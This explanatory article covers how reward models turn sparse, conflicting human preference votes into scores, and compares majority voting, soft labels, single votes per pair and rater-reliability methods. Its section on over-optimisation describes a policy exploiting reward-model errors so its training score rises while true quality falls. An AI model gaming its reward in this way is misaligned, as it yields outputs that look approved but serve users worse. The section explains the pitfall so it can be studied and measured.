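# Combining few and conflicting human preference labels in reward models

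## How human votes become a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a story is engaging or a refusal is reasonable. Human raters read a prompt with two responses and vote for the better one. Developers use these votes to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response to a prompt a numerical score. They then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly.

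Turning human votes into a reward score relies on three assumptions, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026): each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the votes of raters who disagree recovers the right answer. The third assumption is statistical and is hard to meet with few votes.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂) for the scores of two responses to the prompt x, and m for the difference between them, the margin. Then

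P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), with m = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

This is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%, but no finite margin gives 100%.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list the conditions for the formula to describe human votes. Every response must have one fixed value. Each rater must judge that value with a personal bias, and across raters the difference between the biases on two responses must follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. The formula then gives the share of raters who would prefer the first response, so a margin of 0.85 means that 70% would choose it. The same formula also follows if the randomness comes from the act of judging rather than from differences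 between raters. A fitted margin alone therefore cannot show whether raters disagree with each other or whether each rater's own choices vary.

To fit the scores, developers minimise a log-loss. For a pair with label c it is

loss = −[ c · log P + (1 − c) · log(1 − P) ].

If a single rater voted, c is 1 when the first response won and 0 when it lost. When several raters voted, a hard label reduces their votes to one winner, usually by majority, so c is again 1 or 0. A soft label instead sets c to the share of raters who preferred the first response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that such fractions fit into the Bradley-Terry loss directly. The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of them would not change it. Scores for responses to different prompts are therefore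 not comparable, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*.

The formula suits a sports league, where every team plays many matches, and Chatbot Arena, a public site on which people compare chatbots. By the count that Sun and colleagues cite, 130 models on Chatbot Arena shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model. In reward data, a response is typically compared with one other response, once, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Fitting works only because a reward model computes its scores from features of the text, so a vote on one pair also shifts the scores of similar responses to other prompts. For an unusual prompt, other pairs may provide little evidence.

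Next comes the policy. Developers usually update it with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO or GRPO, and what they maximise has the form

average reward score − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started from. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the starting model's. The constant β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. A simpler method, best-of-n, draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward score, without changing the policy's weights.

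### Three ways in which labels are thin

A dataset of forty thousand pairs can still be sparse in three ways, and existing remedies address different ones.

A preference dataset may have few votes per pair. MultiPref, a public dataset, has four votes on each pair, which is more than usual. Two come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. When *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref to train reward models, it kept one randomly chosen vote per pair "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

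A preference dataset may have few ratings per rater, which makes it harder to tell whether a rater is careless, has unusual tastes or simply grades harshly. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that NVIDIA's dataset of the same name has 40,476 pairs and over 6,400 raters. With three retained votes per pair, that comes to about 19 retained votes per rater. MultiPref has far more votes per rater: its 227 raters averaged about 184 each.

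A preference dataset may also have few pairs per behaviour, meaning a particular kind of request or response. HelpSteer3's coding section has 8,857 pairs, but only 1.0% of them, about 90, concern the scripting language Bash. Its multilingual section has 8,063 pairs, of which about 170 are in Indonesian. For the earlier HelpSteer2, NVIDIA sorted prompts into roughly 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them, and the 10,681 pairs left after filtering average ten or eleven per topic. Collecting more votes on existing pairs would not increase any of these counts.

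A preference dataset can have many raters per prompt or a wide range of prompts without having both. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the same 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, so each prompt has many ratings but there are few prompts. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held their own conversations with language models and scored the 68,371 responses. The conversations cover a wide range of subjects, but only the person who wrote a prompt scored the responses to it.

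### How far raters agree

Public datasets often contain only one combined label per pair, not the individual votes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual votes for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about the winner, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. They also computed Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighted version in the table penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

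| Dataset | What people judged | Votes or ratings per item | Raters | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 response pairs | 4 | 227 | 39% of pairs diverge; kappa 0.268 | Zhang and colleagues; *ResponseRank* |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 response pairs after filtering | 3 to 5, average 3.41 | about 1,000 | Before filtering: 24% of pairs diverge; kappa 0.389 | Zhang and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
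| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 response pairs | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | over 6,400 | After filtering: kappa 0.890 | Wang and colleagues |
| PRISM | 68,371 single responses | 1 | 1,500 | No overlap between raters | Kirk and colleagues |
| PluriHarms | 150 prompts | 100 | 100 | Widest spread at middle-to-high harm | Li and colleagues |

Much of the gap between 0.268 and 0.890 comes from filtering rather than from differences in how readily raters agreed. In HelpSteer2, kappa for the helpfulness scores that raters gave to single responses started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified its guidelines, removed raters who rarely agreed with others, and kept only the three scores closest together for each response. NVIDIA then dropped the samples with the widest remaining disagreement, about a tenth of the total, and kappa reached 0.791. In all, NVIDIA and its vendor discarded about half of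 the annotations. Clearer guidelines may well produce real agreement, but removing dissenting scores raises kappa even when raters agree no more than before.

Another common measure is the average share of raters on the majority side. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports 63% for MultiPref and 74% for HelpSteer2. These figures overstate agreement because a few votes nearly always lean one way by chance, which this measure, unlike kappa, doesn't correct for. Three fair coin flips give an average majority share of 75%, and four give 69%. Ties, which make up about 26% of the votes in the part of MultiPref that *ResponseRank* used, further complicate the count.

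Even a hundred ratings don't establish whether the people who gave them would answer the same way twice. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict flipped between harmful and harmless on 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points out of 100.

### What developers do with the votes

Developers have published little about how they turn human votes into reward scores. In 2024 the HelpSteer2 team complained that Meta had disclosed using over a million comparisons for Llama 2, but for Llama 3 had given only a total of 10 million samples that combined preference data with other training data. Evidence of the general practice therefore has to come from researchers. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that taking the majority vote was standard, and in 2026 Ghafouri and colleagues still described reward models as being trained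 to predict the majority label, with high-disagreement pairs filtered out or down-weighted.

NVIDIA described in 2025 how it combined human votes for HelpSteer3. No comparable account appears to be public for the 2025 and 2026 models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Three to five raters judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. NVIDIA discarded a pair if any rater found neither response valid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three votes that agreed most and discarded the pair if those votes were more than 2 points apart. Otherwise, it averaged the three votes and rounded the result to a whole number. NVIDIA kept pairs that rounded to zero in the public release but did not use them to train the reward model.

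The rule can turn a strong disagreement into a firm label and discard a mild one, as two invented examples show. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −3, +2 and +3. The rule keeps the first three, averages them to −2.33 and records −2, meaning that the first response is better. The label doesn't reflect the two raters who clearly preferred the other response. Now suppose three raters give −1, −1 and +1. The average is −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the rule drops the pair from training.

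### Two votes against a hundred

Two raters compared the responses in pair A, and both preferred the first. A hundred raters compared the responses in pair B, and 70 preferred the first. The preference in pair B is clearly better supported.

Now fit the Bradley-Terry model to each pair on its own by maximum likelihood, that is, choose the margin under which the observed votes were most probable. With k votes out of n for the first response, and P the probability that the margin implies, the quantity to maximise is

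k · log P + (n − k) · log(1 − P).

Its slope with respect to the margin is k − nP, which is zero when P equals k/n, so the best margin is log(k / (n − k)). For pair B, this is log(70/30), or 0.85. For pair A, the formula divides 2 by 0, so there is no finite best margin. Any increase in the margin improves the fit. The combined loss on the two votes is 0.63 at a margin of 1, 0.013 at a margin of 5 and less than 0.0001 at a margin of 10. Fitting therefore pushes pair A's margin towards infinity on the basis of two votes, while pair B's stays at 0.85 with a hundred.

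The votes do not justify this. If raters were evenly divided on pair A, two of them would still both choose the first response a quarter of the time. If they were evenly divided on pair B, 70 or more out of 100 would choose the first response only about once in 25,000 trials. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of raters who prefer the first response is 16% to 100% for A and 60% to 79% for B. Pair A's two votes are therefore consistent with most raters preferring the second response.

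Hard labels do not solve this problem. They give pair B a target of 1 too, so the loss now pushes the margin for both pairs towards infinity, as it would for a pair whose votes split 51 to 49. Entering every vote as a separate training example does not help either. Pair B then counts fifty times as much as pair A in the total loss, but the margin that best fits pair A is still infinite.

In a real reward model the margin stays finite, because the same weights have to serve every pair and developers stop training after a few passes over the data. With soft labels, training stops pushing pair B's margin up once it reaches 0.85, but it keeps pushing pair A's margin up, more and more weakly, until training ends. How much harm an inflated margin does depends partly on how developers use the scores. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) stresses that PPO uses the size of a score, whereas best-of-n needs only the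 order. An exaggerated margin between two correctly ordered responses therefore doesn't change a best-of-n choice between them. If pair A's two raters happened to be unrepresentative, the order is wrong too, which harms both methods.

### Ignorance and division

Soft labels also discard the number of raters. If two raters split 1–1 over one pair and a hundred split 50–50 over another, both pairs have a soft label of one half and a best margin of zero, so the reward model treats them identically.

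A 1–1 split and a 50–50 split of 100 votes reflect very different states of knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, and more votes would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is real variation in preferences, which remains however many people vote. The uncertainty after the 1–1 split is mostly epistemic, because even if 90% of all raters preferred the first response, two of them drawn at random would split 18% of the time. After the 50–50 split, the overall share lies between 40% and 60% with 95% confidence. People are divided on that pair, and a thousand more votes would only measure that division more precisely.

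Halpern and colleagues distinguish the true share p of raters who prefer a response from the share observed in n votes. The expected squared gap between the two is p(1 − p)/n. If raters are evenly divided, the typical gap is 35 percentage points with two votes, 25 with MultiPref's four, and 5 with a hundred. Even a model that predicted every true share perfectly would show this gap when tested against the observed shares.

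Even when raters are known to be divided, the division can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and traced over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as the length or complexity of a response or an ambiguous prompt. Outright errors in a response played a part in only 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so a lot of disagreement looks like a matter of taste. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some raters may have no view and answer only because the form requires an answer, while others may disagree because some take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean emotionally supportive. A 50–50 split may come from two camps, a hundred near-random answers or a badly worded question. More votes will confirm the split, but finding its cause requires asking the same people again or asking them in a different way.

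### Over-optimisation

Developers optimise the reward score as a proxy for quality. Over-optimisation means raising that score past the point where true quality stops rising or begins to fall. It can happen whenever some scores are wrong. If sixteen equally good responses have scores that scatter around the truth by chance, best-of-16 keeps the one with the largest upward error, and best-of-1,000 would on average keep one with a larger error. Reinforcement learning has the same effect gradually, since each update makes overrated responses more probable. Sparse labels produce such errors. If two like-minded raters have given some kind of response an inflated margin, the policy will drift towards it. The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts but does not correct the scores. People cannot judge every response that a policy produces during training, so experimenters usually measure quality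 with a gold reward, most often from a larger reward model that plays no part in the training. Over-optimisation then shows up as a gold reward that levels off or drops while the training score is still rising.

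## The case for more pairs with one label each

The simplest remedy for sparse labels is to buy more of them, each for a new pair. Developers who do this fit the Bradley-Terry model to one vote per pair and don't correct individual votes. Many of the labels will be wrong. The argument for accepting these errors is that a reward model averages them out across similar pairs, and that the money for a second vote on an old pair could buy a label for a new pair instead.

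### How a network averages over pairs

A reward model uses the same weights for every pair. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs in which one response answers the question directly and the other rambles. Each pair has one vote, and 700 of the votes favor the direct answer. If nothing else in the text distinguishes the pairs, the network gives them all about the same margin. The best common margin is log(700/300), or 0.85, the same margin pair B got from a hundred votes split 70–30. The 300 contrary votes keep the margin finite. A margin grows without limit, as pair A's did, only when the network can distinguish that pair from the others.

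Sun and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the true reward varies smoothly with the numerical features of a response, a suitable network trained on enough comparisons recovers the differences between scores. The guarantee is weaker for lopsided pairs, because a small error in the predicted probability becomes a large error in the score difference. Moving the probability from 50% to 51% changes the difference by 0.04, but moving it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70. The theorem describes what happens as the dataset grows and doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

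### A budget of 3,000 votes

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 votes, and each vote is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. "Right" here means that the rater picks the response that most raters would prefer. The developer could buy one vote on each of 3,000 pairs, or three votes on each of 1,000 pairs and take the majority. A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or exactly two are:

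0.7³ + 3 · 0.7² · 0.3 = 0.784.

The majority labels are more accurate, but there are a third as many. To compare the two options, we can write each vote as +1 or −1. With an error rate of e, the average vote is then (1 − 2e) times the correct value. The number of labels needed for a given precision therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², so each label is worth about (1 − 2e)² of a perfect one. The same factor appears in the minimum number of labels required by the main theorem of *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017).

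The table applies this measure to four ways of allocating the 3,000 votes. The last column gives the margin a network would learn for a group of similar pairs on which 70% of raters prefer the first response.

| Use of 3,000 votes | Labelled pairs | Labels that are right | Information units | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 3,000 | 70% | 480 | 0.85 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 78.4% | 323 | 1.29 |
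| Majority of five | 600 | 83.7% | 272 | 1.64 |
| Three votes, keep only unanimous pairs | about 370 | 92.7% | 270 | 2.54 |

Single votes give the most information and the right reward margin. Each vote is a random draw from the raters, so across many similar pairs the share of votes for the first response approaches the 70% of raters who prefer it. Majority voting and filtering both overstate how much raters agree. Filtering for unanimity produces the cleanest labels in the table, but it triples the margin.

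Much of the advantage of single votes, however, comes from the information that majority voting discards. If the developer kept all three votes on each of the 1,000 pairs, for instance as a soft label, the measure would again give 480 units, 157 more than with majority voting. The remaining advantage of new pairs is that 3,000 can cover more kinds of request than 1,000, which the measure doesn't count.

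The comparison also assumes that a new pair costs nothing beyond the vote. If preparing a pair costs as much as one vote, the same budget buys either 1,500 pairs with one vote each, worth 240 units, or 750 pairs with three votes each, worth 242 units. Preparation usually costs much less than a vote because language models write responses cheaply, but a prompt that needs an expert to write it could easily cost more.

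### When errors do not cancel

Averaging over similar pairs works only if the label errors don't all favor the same kind of response. If most raters overvalue length, the network will learn to reward length, and more pairs will reinforce this. Repeat votes don't help either, because three raters with the same bias will agree on the wrong response. Repeat votes do help when one rater supplied most of the votes on a topic, because votes from other people dilute that rater's habits.

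New pairs must also be informative about the same behaviour. Ten thousand extra pairs of chat responses may add little to what a reward model learns from the roughly 90 Bash pairs in HelpSteer3. If a developer cannot find more Bash prompts, repeat votes on the existing pairs may be the only way to learn more about them. The measure also does not distinguish between 3,000 pairs drawn from 3,000 prompts and 3,000 pairs drawn from 50 prompts, though the second set would cover far fewer situations.

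A large network trained for many passes can also memorise labels, using accidental details of each pair to fit the wrong votes as closely as the right ones. Each pair then behaves like pair A, with one vote driving its margin upwards. Stopping training early limits this.

### Experiments on repeated labels

Researchers studied the choice between new items and repeat labels long before RLHF, mostly for classification. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) took twelve datasets with known answers, generated labels with a fixed error rate and trained decision trees on them. Neither choice was always better. On a mushroom dataset with labels that were 60% correct, adding labels to 100 existing examples improved accuracy more than labelling new ones. When labels were 80% correct and there were only 50 examples to start from, labelling new examples was better. More data helps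 most while each new example still improves the model quickly, and after that cleaner labels help more.

Cost changed the result, as the arithmetic above suggests it would. When preparing an example cost three times as much as a label, and labels were right 60% of the time, five labels per example beat one on eleven of the twelve datasets and tied on the other. Sheng and colleagues acknowledged that real raters, unlike their simulated ones, would probably make correlated errors. Their decision trees also differ greatly from a pretrained language model, which already represents in detail which texts are similar and so can average over more of them.

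Khetan and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to single labels, but they used a special training method that estimates each worker's reliability by comparing the worker's labels with the model's predictions. They proved that, for a fixed number of labels, one per example is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The raters in the budget example are right less often than that. At 70% accuracy, the theorem's upper limit on the model's error is about a quarter lower with three labels per example than with one. This limit describes the worst case, which may be far from the typical case, so it doesn't show that three labels are better, but the theorem doesn't support single labels at this accuracy either.

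The evidence for collecting single labels from less accurate workers comes from experiments. With a budget of 1.2 million simulated labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Khetan and colleagues varied the number of labels per image from one to nine and got the lowest error with one. They found the same with 35,000 real crowdworker annotations of photographs. But on another image dataset, where only a fifth of the simulated workers were competent and the rest answered at random, only the new method did best with one label per image. A standard method of estimating reliability improved as labels per image rose from one to five.

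Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translation quality from professional translators, with three raters for each translated document. They drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies that ranked competing translation systems, and checked how often a second study confirmed every significant difference found in the first. For both English–German and English–Chinese, rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice. Differences between documents evidently added more noise than differences between raters.

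This supports spreading votes widely even when no network averages them. But ranking about a dozen systems requires only a good average for each, while a reward model has to score individual responses. Riley and colleagues also caution that their raters knew the task very well, and that a stable ranking can still be wrong. If all the raters shared a bias, it would appear in every simulated study.

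### Tests on preference data

Sun and colleagues tested how wrong labels and small datasets affect reward models. They used prompts from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and simulated human votes with a gold reward model. The simulated votes were more often wrong when two responses had similar scores. One set of experiments kept the number of labels at 40,000 and varied the error rate from 5% to 38%. Another varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. The researchers judged each reward model by the gold reward of the response it scored highest out of 500.

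They also compared the Bradley-Terry loss with a plain classification loss. The classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the predicted log-odds of winning are used as the reward score. This ignores the opponent, so a mediocre response that beat a terrible one counts as a winner. The classifier still lost less quality as label errors increased, and Bradley-Terry was better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. When they varied the number of labels at an intermediate error rate, the classifier was better throughout and improved more steadily with additional data.

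These results are encouraging for the case for single labels, because reward models remained useful with error rates like those in the budget example. However, the conditions made it easier for errors to average out. The simulated errors were independent, and the reward models were small networks or decision trees that used fixed features of the text, which left less room for memorising than training a whole language model would. Sun and colleagues also never collected a second vote on a pair, so their results show the effect of adding labels but not whether repeat votes would have helped more.

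Their analysis suggests another way to get cleaner labels without repeat votes. Under their assumptions, doubling the spread in quality among responses to each prompt raises raters' accuracy from 67.5% to 77.8%. That is nearly the accuracy of a majority of three, with a third of the votes. Comparing responses to different prompts also widens the gaps in quality, and in the experiments it produced better reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. A gold reward model can compare a recipe with a tax calculation, but human raters may find such a comparison meaningless. Easy comparisons also teach a reward model little about choosing between two good responses. Developers can instead select pairs by how much their labels would teach the model, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), where a language model supplies the labels.

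Adding more pairs does not always help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a collection of 16 million preference pairs, reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small initial set brought almost no improvement, while adding pairs curated by people and AI brought steady gains. With 290,000 curated pairs, a reward model with 8 billion parameters surpassed the best earlier open model with 70 billion. If errors in the uncurated pairs had been independent, 12 million labels should have averaged them out, so shared errors or repetitive content are the likelier explanation. Curation changed both the pairs and their labels, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

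Human labels in that project cost only an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair, so the 3,000 votes in the example would cost between $300 and $2,100. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced the project's labels over about nine months. A group that small could label consistently and still pass on its own tastes, and collecting more pairs from the same people would not reveal this.

Some evidence from AI annotators favors keeping labels simple. *AIR* (2025) compared ways of having language models score responses and recommends scoring each response separately, using the model's most probable answer, rather than combining scores in more elaborate ways. This is weak evidence about human votes, because repeated answers from one language model share its errors, while votes from different people may not share the same errors.

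Spreading votes over as many prompts as possible isn't always best for testing reward models either. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) simulated test sets with a fixed number of noisy comparisons. Using fewer prompts with more responses each predicted best-of-n results better, although the benefit soon faded when the total number of comparisons was small, and it made no clear difference for PPO. They also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality, so an extra percentage point of accuracy from more pairs or cleaner labels may not improve the policy.

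None of these experiments trains reward models on a fixed total of human votes while varying the number per pair. *ResponseRank* includes single-vote runs with fewer pairs, but does not add votes to the remaining pairs. A researcher could make the fixed-total comparison with MultiPref by training one reward model on a single vote for each of its 10,461 pairs and another on all four votes for a quarter of the pairs.

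### What single votes hide

The main objection to single labels is that they cannot show whether annotators disagree about a pair. If each pair in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had only one label, the many pairs on which annotators disagreed would look no different from the rest.

Averaging over similar pairs recovers only part of the information that single votes leave out. Suppose 70% of single votes in some group of pairs go to the more detailed response. Raters may be divided 70–30 on every pair, or they may all prefer the detailed response on 40% of the pairs and be evenly divided on the rest. Single votes would split 70–30 in both cases, and unless the two kinds of pairs can be distinguished from their text, the reward model will learn a margin of 0.85 for all of them. A second vote on each pair would agree with the first 58% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. Collecting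 a second vote on 300 pairs, using a tenth of the budget, would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart, but not to identify the contested pairs.

The budget example also treats the 30% of votes against the majority as errors, which may be reasonable for a factual question. But if 30% of people actually prefer shorter answers, the network averages away their preference, and more data will make it do so more reliably.

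Filtering out split pairs makes this worse, because the developer pays for the votes that reveal a disagreement and then discards them. In the example, filtering removes 63% of the pairs, including most of those on which raters are really divided. The reward model then trains almost entirely on pairs with a clear winner, so it has few examples to learn from where the margin should be close to zero.

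## The case for estimating how reliable each rater is

Majority voting and training on single votes both count every rater equally. Researchers who estimate reliability think this wastes information. They attribute most conflict between votes to errors that raters make when they get tired, misread a prompt or don't know enough to judge an answer. Some raters make far more errors than others, so a reward model should learn more from the reliable ones. Identifying them requires only ordinary votes and a record of who cast each one.

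### Weighing three votes

Suppose one rater picks the better response 90% of the time, and two others each do so 60% of the time. As in the budget example, "better" means the response most raters would prefer. If the first rater votes for response 1 and the other two for response 2, a majority vote selects response 2.

We assume that the raters err independently and that each response was equally likely to be better before the votes. These three votes have a probability of 0.9 · 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.144 if response 1 is better and 0.1 · 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.036 if response 2 is better. The first probability is four times the second, so response 1 is better with a probability of 0.80.

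Logarithms turn this calculation into a weighted vote. A rater with accuracy a gets a weight of log(a / (1 − a)), which is 2.20 for the first rater and 0.41 for each of the other two, or 0.81 together. The difference of 1.39 again corresponds to a probability of 0.80. At least six raters with 60% accuracy would have to agree to outweigh the first rater. A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight.

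A majority vote of these three raters would be right 79% of the time, while the weighted vote would be right 90% of the time because the two weaker raters could never outvote the stronger one. If all three were equally accurate, the two rules would always agree. The gain from weighting therefore depends on how much the raters differ in accuracy, and on knowing how accurate each one is.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

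Developers can measure accuracy with test questions whose answers they already know, but few open-ended requests have such an answer. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates together. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to pairs of responses with three possible answers: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each rater has a table of nine probabilities, one for each combination of true answer and vote. The calculation is a loop:

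1. Give each pair provisional probabilities for the three answers, for instance the share of votes for each.
2. Use these probabilities to fill in each rater's table. The chance that a rater votes "tie" when the first response is better, for example, is the share of ties among that rater's votes, with each pair counted in proportion to the probability that its first response is better.
3. Average the probabilities over all pairs to estimate how common each true answer is.
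4. Recalculate the probabilities for each pair. For each possible answer, multiply its overall frequency by the probability of every vote on the pair given that answer, then scale the three products so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

Steps 2 and 3 are the maximisation step and step 4 is the expectation step, which is why the method is called expectation-maximisation. No round makes the observed votes less probable, but the loop can settle on a solution that is better than similar solutions but not the best overall.

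The loop can overrule a majority, as the three raters from the example show. Suppose they vote on the same 100 pairs, nobody knows their accuracies, and each rater has a single accuracy instead of a full table. If their votes split in proportion to their true accuracies, all three agree on 34 pairs, the first rater disagrees with the other two on 18, and each of the others is alone on 24. Judged against the majority, the first rater appears 82% accurate and the others 76%. The first expectation step therefore gives the first rater's lone votes only a 31% chance of being right. That chance passes 50% in the sixth round and eventually reaches 80%, while the estimated accuracies settle at 90%, 60% and 60%.

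The evidence for each rater's reliability is how often they agree with the others. Each weaker rater agrees with the stronger one on 58 pairs, but the two weaker raters agree with each other on only 52, hardly more than chance. This inference fails if raters share a bias. If both weaker raters favoured longer responses, they would agree more often, and the estimation loop could wrongly rate them as more reliable than the stronger rater.

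### From answers to reward scores

Dawid and Skene's method estimates one set of error rates for each rater, regardless of how close the two responses in a pair are. If step 4 leaves a pair evenly divided between the first and second response, a vote for either counts as half right, so a careful rater who handles many close pairs appears less accurate. Huang and colleagues argue that estimating the answers jointly prevents this, but the formula has no term for a pair's difficulty.

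Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and three co-authors published in 2013, adds one by combining rater accuracy with the Bradley-Terry model. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, write its central formula as

P(rater k votes for the first response) = q · σ(m) + (1 − q) · σ(−m).

Here σ is the logistic function, m is the margin, and q is the chance that rater k reports the preference implied by the scores rather than its opposite. With q = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and with q = 0.5 every vote is a coin flip. Disagreeing on a pair with a small margin now lowers a rater's estimated reliability only a little, since even reliable raters often split on such pairs. But pair A's margin can still grow without limit, because as long as q is above 0.5, a larger margin always makes two agreeing votes more likely.

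Crowd-BT scores a fixed list of items. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) instead computes the preference from features of the items, as a reward model does. In its expectation step, the log-odds that the first response is better are the model's margin plus the weights of the votes for it, minus the weights of the votes against it. Even a pair with a single vote can then provide evidence about its rater. Suppose the model scores the second response higher by a margin of 3, and one rater votes for the first. If the rater is 90% accurate, the vote has a weight of 2.20, so the log-odds that it is right are 2.20 − 3 = −0.80, which is a probability of 31%. If the rater is 60% accurate, the probability is 7%.

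Hosseini and colleagues use a different formula, P = σ(α · m), in which α is a trust value for each rater. A value near zero makes the rater's votes uninformative, and a negative value reverses them. They tested it on robot-control tasks with simulated raters, three reliable and one systematically reversed. On a manipulation task, robots trained with signed trust succeeded about 85% of the time. The success rate was roughly half that with a method that filters suspicious individual votes, and near zero with equal weights. On a walking task with two reliable raters, two random ones and one reversed, signed trust reached a score of about 950, while a reward model using Crowd-BT's formula levelled off around 850. The simulated raters keep the same tendency on every pair, but real raters may not.

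### Results with language models

Recent work on language models mostly applies these ideas to direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability w that each label is correct, using the policy's current scores and the rater's estimated reliability. It uses w as a soft label in the loss and updates the rater's reliability towards the average w of their labels. At the start of DPO all scores are equal, so every label has a w of 0.9, the initial reliability. As training continues, labels that contradict the scores lose weight. If the rater's reliability is still 0.9 and the scores favour the rejected response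 by a margin of 3, w is 0.31. The label still pulls the policy towards the response the rater chose, but only about a quarter as strongly as in plain DPO.

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues had no information about individual raters and treated all labels as coming from one. They measured results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares the policy's answers with reference answers. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% with a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama 3. Label smoothing, which assumes a fixed error rate for all labels, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and training method. The Mistral result depended heavily on the settings. Seven other choices of initial reliability or update speed gave win rates between 30.1% and 33.4%, above plain DPO but well below 35.5%.

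Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which Huang and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, estimates reliability before training. It runs Dawid and Skene's loop, drops pairs whose most probable answer is a tie, and labels the rest with their most probable winner. It then weights each pair by how much its reliable raters agree. In the main version, the weight runs from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous pair. In the three-vote example, RGPO would probably choose the accurate rater's answer, but that rater accounts for only 43% of the total reliability, so the pair's weight would be about 0.51, close to the minimum.

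The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for both methods when applied to DPO.

| Method and dataset | Model | Before training | Plain DPO | DPO with reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO, MultiPref | Mistral 7B | 21.1% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RE-PO, MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 29.7% | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RGPO, MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO, MultiPref | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
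| RGPO, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RGPO, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |

Estimating reliability improved every result in the table, by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points. On a second benchmark of harder requests, after training on MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama 3's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered Qwen's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Training Qwen on HelpSteer2 with DPO made it worse, and RGPO recovered less than half of the loss.

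Much of RE-PO's benefit may come from discounting labels that contradict the policy, rather than from knowing which raters are reliable. RE-PO improved DPO by 3.3 to 7.0 points when it treated all labels as coming from one rater, and by 3.0 to 4.4 points on MultiPref, where it tracked 227 raters separately. The datasets differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

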